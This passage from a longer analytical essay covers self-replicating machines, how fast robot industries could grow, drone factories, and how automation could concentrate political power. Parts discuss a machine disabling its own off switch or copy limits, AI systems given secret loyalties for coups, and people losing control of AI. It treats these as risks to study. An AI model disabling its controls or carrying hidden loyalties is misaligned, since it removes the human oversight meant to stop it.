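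The main difficulty for his argument is closure. A zebra mussel builds its whole body from what it finds in a lake, but a machine would need an entire industry to find and refine metals and make motors and chips. EcoBot-III, the robot that ran on wastewater, could collect its own energy but couldn't make a new pump when one broke. The control problem is also larger than the comparison with insects suggests. NASA estimated that the program for its lunar factory might need up to a trillion bits, about 100 times its estimate for the human genome. Evolution assembled such instructions without intelligence, but it took billions of years.

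The smallpox example partly answers this objection. The smallpox virus cannot reproduce without the machinery of its host's cells, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people. A machine that depended on human industry could also do harm by living off it, for instance by taking parts from other machines. The robots at Columbia grew by absorbing modules, and some of those modules could have come from other robots.

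Such a machine could not outgrow its supply of stolen parts, however. If people had made a million compatible modules, a machine that needed seven for each copy could make at most about 143,000 copies, and only if nobody intervened. People could also change the connectors or stop making the modules. A virus is less limited because its hosts' bodies keep producing the cells it needs.

Machines are also less likely to evolve by accident than the comparison suggests. A digital description can include checks that detect copying errors, so a builder could make mutations extremely rare, but a builder who wanted the machines to evolve could leave the checks out.

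### Biological and microscopic replicators

Bacteria already solve the closure problem. A common gut bacterium can make every part of itself in about an hour from sugar, water and a few salts. It needs no factory because it builds everything from a small set of molecules that are easy to obtain or make.

In the debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots to do laboratory research and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. This might happen before humanoid robots are good enough to run an industry. Lee agrees that sufficiently capable AI would probably "figure something out", but thinks it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He also points out that engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in other respects, but cannot yet build a machine with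 a bird's efficiency and ability to land on a branch.

Experiments with living material are at an early stage. In 2021 Kriegman and colleagues reported that clusters of frog cells swimming in a dish pushed loose cells into piles, and some of the piles became new swimming clusters. A computer search found a cluster shape that kept this going for more generations. People supplied the loose cells, and the process stopped after a few generations. The clusters did reproduce from parts, but those parts were living cells that already contained nearly all the machinery that would be hard to build.

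Others have proposed building replicators atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described such machines in 1986 and warned that they might spread out of control, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine. Drexler later argued that atomic-scale manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, because small machines fixed inside a factory would be more efficient.

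A microscopic replicator could be dangerous without helping AI survive. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves but don't make chips or repair power lines. To sustain an AI population, replicators would also have to produce computers or a substitute for them, which might bring back many of the difficulties of the chip industry. Living replicators are therefore much stronger evidence for Hossaini's claim that simple replicators can do great harm than for the claim that AI could soon survive without people.

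In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The harm could be severe because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. The scientists thought that making them was at least a decade away.

### Limits that designers could build in

If a replicator depends on something from outside, whoever supplies it can stop the copying. The lunar factory's vitamin parts would give their supplier this control, even though the team planned them only to save money. A designer could also make a machine dependent on purpose. In 2015, teams at Harvard and Yale altered bacteria so that they could not live without an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. Their best strains left no detectable survivors when deprived of it.

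Designers could instead withhold the description from the machine. In a "broadcast architecture", the replicator has no complete tape and receives its instructions from a transmitter, so copying stops when the transmissions stop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the lunar study as a partial forerunner, since it considered having workers on Earth control the factory directly. This approach works only while the machine cannot store the full set of instructions, because a stored set would serve as a tape.

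NASA also suggested a counter in the program that stops copying after a fixed number of generations. In one of its plans, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making other products, so after three generations there are 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Operators could also cut a factory's power by remote signal, because its energy comes from a central supply. NASA's study team expected large populations of small machines to be harder to control, and considered building predator machines to dismantle them.

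Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would restrict machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would be a poor test for dangerous replicators. It would cover solar aircraft and wave-powered sea robots, which cannot copy themselves, and miss a self-copying factory that ran on grid electricity. His other proposal, auditing digital systems for unexplained energy use, would interfere less with harmless machines.

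A capable machine might remove these limits itself. The lunar team asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable an off switch inside itself. They thought it would need at least to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and alter its own hardware. A self-repairing factory could probably alter its own hardware and inspect itself at least to some extent.

People have reasons to remove the limits too. NASA imagined companies selling a "mule", a factory that can make other goods but cannot copy itself, and predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore that ability. With a working kit, a buyer could turn one factory into hundreds. An army would have a different reason to remove the limits, because an enemy could cut off its supply of vitamin parts.

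Some of these limits are harder to remove than others. Someone with access to the program can delete a copy counter in minutes, and someone who steals the instructions can defeat a broadcast architecture. To end a factory's dependence on outside chips, its owner would have to build a chip industry or find a design that works with simpler chips.

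## How fast robots could multiply

NASA's study team assumed that its lunar factory could copy itself in a year. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that if machines did all the work, industry on Earth could copy itself in about a year at first and in much less time later. They wrote the paper at Forethought and call it a "rough research note", with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

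People would have plenty of time to decide whether to keep workers in mines and power stations if robots took decades to multiply, but most governments would have barely begun to discuss the question if the number of robots grew five-hundredfold in five years.

An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later and go more slowly than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and there is less data on how people do it. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained the system, but would need years to build millions of robots.

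They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs people, who still do the physical work. In the second, robots replace the people, until a set of factories can together make everything it contains. In the third, microscopic machines build things from very small pieces, which is faster because small objects take less time to make. People could choose to stop at any stage.

### People working under AI direction

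In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, like the people with earpieces in Cotra's example. An AI would advise each of them in real time, redesign the work of whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage could begin early because it doesn't need better robots.

Davidson and Hadshar think AI could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI brought everyone up to those standards, output would rise about sixfold (2 × 3). They then suppose that office workers displaced by AI would move into physical work and double the number of manual workers. That would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to ten.

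This is probably too high. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are not enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Some of the best firms are also productive because they hire the best workers, so the first two factors partly count the same thing. With no extra workers and the low end of the ranges in the note (1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms), the gain is only about 2.5 times. Equipment also limits the gain, since a better crew won't get ten times as much steel from a blast furnace already running at capacity.

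The gain would happen only once, whatever its size, because people can work only so efficiently. Further growth would then require more workers or robots.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Doubling time is how long a quantity, such as the number of robots, takes to double. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They use two methods to estimate the doubling time if robots could do all physical work and AI directed them.

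One way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers added 2.6 units of value using 5.4 units of buildings and equipment. If all of that added value were new buildings and equipment, it would match the existing stock in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

The note gives both figures in billions of dollars when they should be in trillions, though this doesn't affect the result. Opportimes (2026), a business news site, reports value added of $2,650 billion for 2022, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives an annual rate of $3,168 billion for the second quarter of 2026. American hotels and other accommodation alone had $579 billion of capital in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The note's formulas also wrongly define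 the doubling time as output divided by capital, which would give about half a year, but its calculations correctly divide capital by output.

Two years is the time the factories would need if the new ones produced nothing until the whole set was complete. If each new machine went to work at once and all its output went into more machines, growth would compound like interest:

doubling time = 0.69 × capital ÷ annual output

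(The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) This gives 1.4 years. But factories take time to build, and if each one took a year to start producing, the doubling time would return to about two years. The simple ratio is therefore a reasonable estimate, even though it leaves out compounding and delay.

The estimate also leaves out some costs. Employees produce part of the value that manufacturers add, so robots would have to replace them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that labour is very roughly half the cost of making capital, but they expect the benefit of running factories day and night to outweigh this. The figures cover only manufacturing, while copying the whole system would also require more mines and power stations.

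They then divide their estimated doubling time of two years by two to four, because very capable AI would run the factories better. This brings it to a year or less, but the adjustment is a guess.

Their other method is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work. If AI directed it with the skill of the best workers, its output would double, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. With continuous reinvestment, the number of robots would double every three and a half months.

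Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling is too fast, partly because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The maker might spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would have to pay for a new factory out of one year's work, and each robot's share of the factory cost would be ten times as high. Building quickly also costs more, and doubling in five months would require new factories within weeks.

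The result depends on how much of the robot's price goes towards the factory. A robot would need about two years to earn the cost of a copy if all of its price did, about 15 months if 30% did, and about ten months if 10% did. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, then halve this, assuming that half the cost of a robot today is wages for thinking that AI could do. This again gives about a year, but they trust this method less than the first.

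*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example in which a robot does $250,000 of work a year, costs $25,000 a year to run, and repays its $100,000 price in under six months. In a slower example from the same paper, automated factories could double their number in two years but use a quarter of their capacity to make other goods, so their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half.

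Davidson and Hadshar say in their main text that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but in their appendix they say "a few years". They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Two years therefore seems a safer starting point than one, unless AI can make factories several times more productive.

### Growth that speeds up

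Products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same amount of work produces twice as many, and the doubling time halves. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd's middle estimate, based on solar energy and other industries, is that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, so they halve after about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar also give three doublings as the average for the whole economy and think one to five is likely for robots.

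Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. One robot then becomes 512 in 5.25 years, instead of the nine years it would take if the doubling time stayed at one year.

| How often the doubling time halves | Time for nine doublings |
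|---|---|
| Never | 9 years |
| After every five doublings | 7 years |
| After every three doublings | 5.25 years |
| After every doubling | 2 years |

Growth like this cannot continue forever. In the three-doubling case, the doubling times are 3 years, 1.5 years, 0.75 years and so on. Their sum never exceeds six years, so the number of robots would become infinite within that time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion efficient humanoids. Extending the cost trends to that number gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second. Doubling in less than a second is absurd for machines the size of a person, so we can learn little from extending these trends so far.

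They therefore use biology to set an upper bound on speed, which they put at doubling in "days or weeks". A pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, and a rat population can double in about six weeks. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

However, animals do not set an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. They also do not show that industry could come close to their speed. A fly feeds on what other living things have made and, like Hossaini's zebra mussel, needs no mines or chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

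Energy also limits how fast robots could multiply. A solar-powered industry cannot double until its panels have generated enough energy to make the same number of panels again, which takes today's panels roughly a year. Better panels or another power source could shorten this time. Duckweed, a floating plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in under two days, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

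### What factories run by people could build by 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from today's factories. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, companies would make about 75 million in 2031. They distrust the trend because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than to double from half a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, so current demand may be a poor guide to future sales.

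Production of four-legged robots is a better guide, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Companies made about 81,000 in 2025, and production was doubling every ten months. Robot arms are an older product. Companies made about 570,000 of them in 2025, and production was doubling about every eight years.

A robot that could do most manual jobs would cause a surge in demand, so Denain and Rivière looked at how production grew in earlier surges. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, yearly growth rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots from ten months to between five and eight.

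The wartime comparison could understate or overstate how fast robots would multiply. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than fighter planes, so they might attract more investment. But wartime governments could order car companies to make weapons. Even with government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

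New factories also take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

By one estimate, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Each worker running the factories would produce 80 to 250 robots a year. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to hold up production, although these figures exclude the people who make the parts.

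Of all the parts, precision gearboxes, or reducers, limit production most. An electric motor spins quickly but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. The limit is the same for a second type, the cycloidal reducer, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. Fifty plants like UBTech's, which is planned to make 10,000 robots a year, would use the whole supply.

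Better hands could lower the limit. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But warehouse robots can manage with simple grippers.

Reducers are also much easier to make than chips. They must be accurate to within micrometres rather than nanometres, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

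Their forecasts for 2030 assume that the surge begins at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The table shows yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
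| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The forecasts for humanoids are lower than the 10 to 30 million implied by earlier production surges, because building new factories and making more gear reducers would take much of the first year. Drone production could increase sooner, since small workshops in Ukraine have made drones in large numbers.

Even if production reached 7 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, only about 6 million would have been built since the surge began. If each did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, they would replace about 35 million workers, a small share of the billions who do physical work.

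### Mines, permits and copper

Critics of the industrial explosion object that robots also need raw materials, and that mines take much longer to open than factories. By one set of averages, finding a deposit and establishing that it is worth mining takes more than ten years, planning and permits take 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6 years. Materials would become expensive, and robot production would have to wait for new mines.

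Even if a new mine takes three years to build, industry can double more often than every three years, because companies can build many mines at once. If the number of robots doubles every year, the industry needs eight times as many mines after three years, and it can start on all of them today.

Building mines ahead of demand works, but it is expensive. If the industry doubles every year and a mine takes three years to open, the industry has to pay now for mines that can supply it at eight times its current size. If mines would take 5% of investment with no delay (an assumption for illustration), a three-year delay raises their share to about 30%. Investors who could double their money every year in robot factories would also expect a mine to return eight times its cost after three years.

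Exploration is a bigger problem because it takes ten years, bringing the total delay to more than 14 years. The industry would have to start work on mines for an economy over 16,000 times its size, and it would not have the resources to do so. Known deposits would cover the first few doublings, and AI might find new ones much faster than people do. If neither were enough, the wait for new mines would slow the growth of robots after those first doublings.

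Permits could add years in some countries, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that governments would be under strong pressure to speed them up. If one country waived its permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. It would still need ore, however, and waiving its own permits would not give it access to deposits in other countries, such as copper in Chile.

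Copper also shows how far away the physical limits are. Covering 2% of the ocean with solar panels, a scenario in the same paper, would raise the world's energy supply about a hundredfold. At 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt, the panels would need about 20 billion tons. Known and estimated deposits come to 6.6 billion tons, enough for about a third of the panels. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than the panels need, but ordinary rock is only about 0.006% copper, so getting one ton from it would mean processing nearly 17,000 tons.

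Copper would therefore allow several doublings before it became a serious obstacle. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages have never capped economic growth in the past, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But past economies took decades to double, and people would have much less time to find these solutions if an industry doubled every year.

### Slow robots and falling wages

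The payback estimate assumes a much better robot than anyone can buy today. In a separate report on robot manipulation, Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and that few have been shown to transfer a skill to new tasks. A robot that worked three times as many hours as a person at a third of the speed would do $40,000 of work a year and take two and a half years to repay $100,000. At a tenth of human speed, it would take more than eight years and would probably wear out before then.

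Breakdowns have a similar effect. If a robot needs two and a half years to earn the cost of a copy but lasts only two, the number of robots will fall unless someone outside the industry pays for more. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that the American company Agility has shown the necessary reliability in some specific applications, but not in general-purpose work. Humanoids must also meet the safety rules for industrial machines, so they cannot spread as quickly as drones did when drone regulation was immature. But those rules mainly protect people nearby, so a factory with no workers might need fewer of them.

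Demand could also weaken as robots became common. The first capable robots would compete with people earning $40,000 a year, but millions of robots would push wages down. If the value of physical work fell by 80%, a robot would do $48,000 worth of work a year and take 25 months to pay for itself instead of five. Cheaper robots would partly offset this. A government that wanted a larger robot industry, or an AI that controlled one, could also keep building robots after it stopped being profitable.

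### Who does the work

The two sets of numbers differ mainly because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the industry, while Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI and robots can do every job in it, including those in mines and gearbox plants.

The industry run by people grows faster at first. If production rises from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, it doubles every six to eight months, compared with about a year for Davidson and Hadshar's robots. A small industry can grow this fast because it can get what it needs from larger ones. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, so no one would have to build new camera factories. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is for the whole industrial system, which has no larger industry to draw on.

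Once robot production used most of the world's supply of some part, people would have to expand the industry that makes it, then the industries that supply that one. If this expansion relied on human labour, growth would slow as workers and skills ran short. If robots could do all the jobs, each new robot would add to the workforce available to relieve the next shortage, and growth could continue or speed up. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would shorten their timelines, at least after the first few waves of production.

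Some people expect much faster growth if superintelligent AI directs the work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of such AI. To reach that from 200,000 a year, production would have to double every month, but even a fast Chinese factory takes six months to build. Converted car plants might help, since a billion humanoids would weigh roughly as much as all the cars the world makes in a year. But the supply of planetary reducers would have to grow 2,000-fold, unless the AI found a design that needed fewer.

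Growth could be rapid without closure, and even if robots could not do every job. With one person for every 100 robots, ten million people could keep a billion robots running. Growth would slow only when the industry could no longer find enough people to do Lee's last 1%.

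## Dual use: weapons, political power and the rules that apply

If ten million people could keep a billion robots running, whoever owned the robots would control a vast amount of labour and need very few people's cooperation to use it. Owners gain power over their workers as soon as they can replace most of them, even if they still need technicians for repairs. This danger doesn't require AI with goals of its own, or machines that could keep running without people.

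### Weapons from a shipping container

LUCAS is an American attack drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Its designers copied Iran's Shahed drone, and US forces have used it in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Altman's *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026) reported in November that the Californian company Machina had won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build the drones at remote locations.

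Machina's production cell has two robot arms and travels in two standard shipping containers. According to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*, the cell measures 20 by 36 feet when installed and weighs 120,000 pounds (54 tonnes). The arms shape metal sheets into the airframe (body and wings) of the LUCAS drone.

Manufacturers normally press sheet metal in a die that fits only one part. Machina's robot arms follow a program, so they can make a different part once someone writes a new program. A cell that makes vehicle panels one week could therefore make drone wings the next. In Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026), the company's chief executive, Edward Mehr, contrasts this flexibility with traditional weapons makers, who he says build "a very custom factory for every product".

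One cell can make an airframe every two to five days, or about 70 to 180 a year, so making 10,000 a year would take between 55 and 137 cells. Machina is developing a factory for up to 50 cells. The factory will also make parts for a Lockheed Martin cruise missile if the parts pass the missile programme's tests.

The LUCAS project is still a trial, running for 18 months at two US sites, with Kuwait as a possible later location. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يراهن على الذكاء الاصطناعي لإنتاج مسيّرات LUCAS*, Mehr says a plant could be ready in about a month but that nobody has guaranteed any orders. A half-size version was unstable in crosswinds, and the company had to move the engine.

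The contract also covers only the airframe. Someone still has to supply the metal and fit an engine, electronics and explosives. UA.News reports a cost of $15,000 to $40,000 for a 12-foot airframe, while Lebanon24 gives a target of $15,000 per drone, compared with an estimated $35,000 for a Shahed. That target is hard to believe if it includes everything inside the drone.

A weapons plant that needs few workers would have advantages for its owner. It could keep working through a labour shortage, and it would be easier to hide, since a warehouse with a few technicians attracts less attention than a factory with a large workforce. It would also employ fewer people who might talk to a journalist or refuse to work, as dockworkers in Genoa did in 2019 when they refused to load equipment onto a Saudi ship because they objected to the war in Yemen. But the plant would still need deliveries of engines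 and explosives, which inspectors or spies could watch.

### Ukraine's workshops

Ukraine has greatly increased its weapons output while still using human workers. It makes about 1,000 interceptor drones a day to destroy other drones in flight, according to *‘Infrastructure is the weapon’* (Livingstone, 2026). Hundreds of manufacturers share the work, so no single strike can stop it, and President Zelenskyy says they could make twice as many if the country could afford it. Știrile ProTV's *Europa investește masiv în armele viitorului* describes one company's partner factories in Ukraine, where 3D printers make the bodies and people fit the motors and navigation chips by hand.

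American companies have also tried simple manual assembly. Vedomosti's *Оборонные компании США перейдут на производство ракет по «модели McDonald’s»* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, describes a workshop in Virginia where people put missiles together from ready-made parts, including model aircraft engines. A new mechanic can learn the job in a month.

Making cheap weapons in large numbers therefore doesn't require worker-free plants. Machina would need 2,000 to 5,000 cells to make 1,000 airframes a day, although a LUCAS is much larger than most interceptors. But Ukraine's method needs thousands of people willing to make weapons, and Ukraine has them because Russia invaded. Automated plants would be more useful to a government that could not find or trust such workers.

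Extra drones are also of little use without trained people. Livingstone reports that some foreign buyers received interceptors without the warheads or the expertise to use them. The Jerusalem Post opinion article *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them* argues that production has already overtaken training. Software may also reduce the need for trained people. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon planned a demonstration for autumn 2026 in which one operator would control a swarm of LUCAS drones.

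Robots are entering other military jobs. Ukrainian units use wheeled and tracked robots to deliver supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers. The American company Foundation markets a humanoid, the Phantom, for military work, but a humanoid whose battery lasts a few hours is poorly suited to a front line with no dependable electricity. Machines with long endurance are more developed. The solar aircraft that crashed in 2022 after 64 days in the air was flying for the US Army, and DARPA has built a ship, the Defiant, with no accommodation for a crew. People still have to maintain both kinds of machine between missions.

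Ignatius's *A US industrial revolution* describes robots from the company Gecko that inspect submarine pipes and missile silos. The robots find faults that people then repair, so they make weapons cheaper to maintain, but the weapons still need maintenance crews.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Robot factories could also change the balance of power between countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative post, discusses whether the leading country in AI could dominate the world through economic growth alone.

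If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more of them and may therefore grow faster as well. The post illustrates this with a formula for a country's output:

output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Here Y is the country's starting output and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose k is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After five years the first has 4 and the second has 1.33, so the first is three times as large. After nine years it is 11 times as large. The formula gives the first country infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only part of the process.

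Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader would need more than half of world output to be sure of winning. The post estimates that the US could reach about 70%, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, so the comparison works only if US output rises eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

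A country that stopped trading would also lose access to parts it cannot make. The post supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the losses might be very unequal. Robots need precision gearboxes, and many of their motors use rare-earth magnets, which mostly come from China. China, in turn, lacks ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. A leader that could not replace one of these imports might lose more than its rivals.

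The post's author is more convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and their systems might then direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robot. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would be in Germany. The author concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This might happen if a small group seized power or if a bloc of allies extended today's controls on AI chips.

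Some authoritarian governments might find that coordination easier, because they could take land, waive permits and order companies to build without persuading voters. In their podcast on the industrial explosion, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. China also has a head start in ordinary automation. According to Ignatius, it installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. That figure reflects China's industrial strength, which authoritarian rule alone cannot explain, since many authoritarian states have hardly any robots.

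Forethought suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This is plausible if a country doubles its output by inventing and building better machines, but a larger economy doesn't by itself bring a lead in technology. India's economy is much larger than that of the Netherlands, but India cannot make ASML's chipmaking machines.

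Rivals would probably respond before they fell that far behind. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could do so with a long enough lead in AI, but only if others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use cyberattacks or bomb data centres to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to give it lasting dominance. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

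Factories take time to build, which gives rivals time to act. If two countries started with equal robot industries, and one industry doubled every year while the other doubled every two years, the faster one would be twice as large as the other after two years and four times as large after four. Satellites would show the new factories long before then. Rivals could cut off supplies or threaten force, so an attempt to outgrow the world peacefully could start a war. Rivals might also copy the leader. In Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, Damon Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to choose slower growth.

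### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler's power at home depends on workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who can strike, desert or refuse to pay. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, members of the special forces refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

A ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear from refusals like this. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson and two colleagues, describes three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that would remain after governments and armies adopted them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

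Robots matter most to the first of these, because software that can run a ministry still cannot hold a street against a crowd. If one operator could control 100 armed drones (an assumption for illustration), a force of 100,000 drones would need 1,000 operators. A ruler could choose 1,000 people for their loyalty and pay them well, which would be much harder with 100,000 soldiers. The drones would also need mechanics, and people could cut off their spare parts, but a coup may be over in days, before a lack of maintenance or parts stops the drones.

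People could also lose political power without a coup. In a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, those institutions could keep running while ordinary people lost their influence over them, even if nobody intended it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could cause people to lose control of AI. A company that lets AI make decisions moves faster than one that waits for human managers, so its competitors do the same. The business then becomes too fast and complicated for people to supervise, and managing it takes still more AI. Eventually people lose the skills to run essential services themselves, and switching the AI off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure,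 because an army without the technology would lose to one that had it.

This account describes a possible process but doesn't measure how far it has gone. Competition also doesn't always lead organizations to replace people with machines. Automatic systems do much of the flying on airliners, but there are still two pilots because regulators require them and pilots' unions defend the rule. Such a rule is harder to keep when the competitor is a foreign army that has not agreed to it.

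### How much independence people would keep

Lo and Zhao model part of this argument mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026). They ask how far natural selection would preserve people's ability to manage without AI, and whether the ability that remained would be enough to control AI.

In the model, people can stay independent of AI or rely on it. Independence is costly, so in a normal generation independent people have fewer children, by a fraction c. In some generations, with probability p, the AI systems that people rely on fail, and only the independent people have children. If a share f of a population is independent, its long-run growth rate is

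p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

A larger f raises the first term, which covers the failures, and lowers the second, which covers normal times. The total is highest when f = p ÷ c, up to a maximum of 1. If independence carries a 30% penalty (c) and AI fails in 6% of generations (p), selection favours 20% independence (f).

Lo and Zhao then assume that people can penalise harmful AI systems by restricting their spread, but only in proportion to people's own independence. In their example, fully independent people could cut a harmful system's spread by 50%, and behaving well reduces an AI system's growth by 20%. Well-behaved systems spread faster than harmful ones only if the penalty exceeds 20%, so more than 40% of people must be independent. With failures in 6% of generations, selection would leave only half the independence needed for control. Failures would have to happen in more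 than 12% of generations for selection to leave enough.

The model's most useful result is that as AI becomes more reliable, people keep less independence and their control weakens. Something similar can happen without natural selection. For example, a hospital that never loses access to its computers has little reason to keep practising with paper records.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions and say the quantities behind them are hard to estimate, so the numbers are not forecasts. Training, laws and fear of disaster also change a population's habits much faster than differences in how many children people have. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed teaching navigation by the stars in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

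More control isn't always better in the model either. If the people judging AI systems sometimes make mistakes, a very severe penalty also falls on some well-behaved systems. Systems that only appear to behave well, or that spread outside human control, can then do better than systems that really behave well. In one example with a 10% error rate, penalties work only if they cut growth by between about 12% and 56%.

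Lo and Zhao conclude that people may need institutions to preserve more independence than individuals would choose for themselves. The black-start tests that experts recommended after the blackout in Spain and Portugal are a small example, because they make grid operators practise a skill they hope never to use.

### Whether votes and property can replace labour

People can have political influence without being needed for their work. Pensioners have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote, and shareholders can dismiss a company's managers without knowing how to do the managers' work. If citizens owned shares in the robots, or taxed them, automation might make people more secure, since they could refuse bad jobs.

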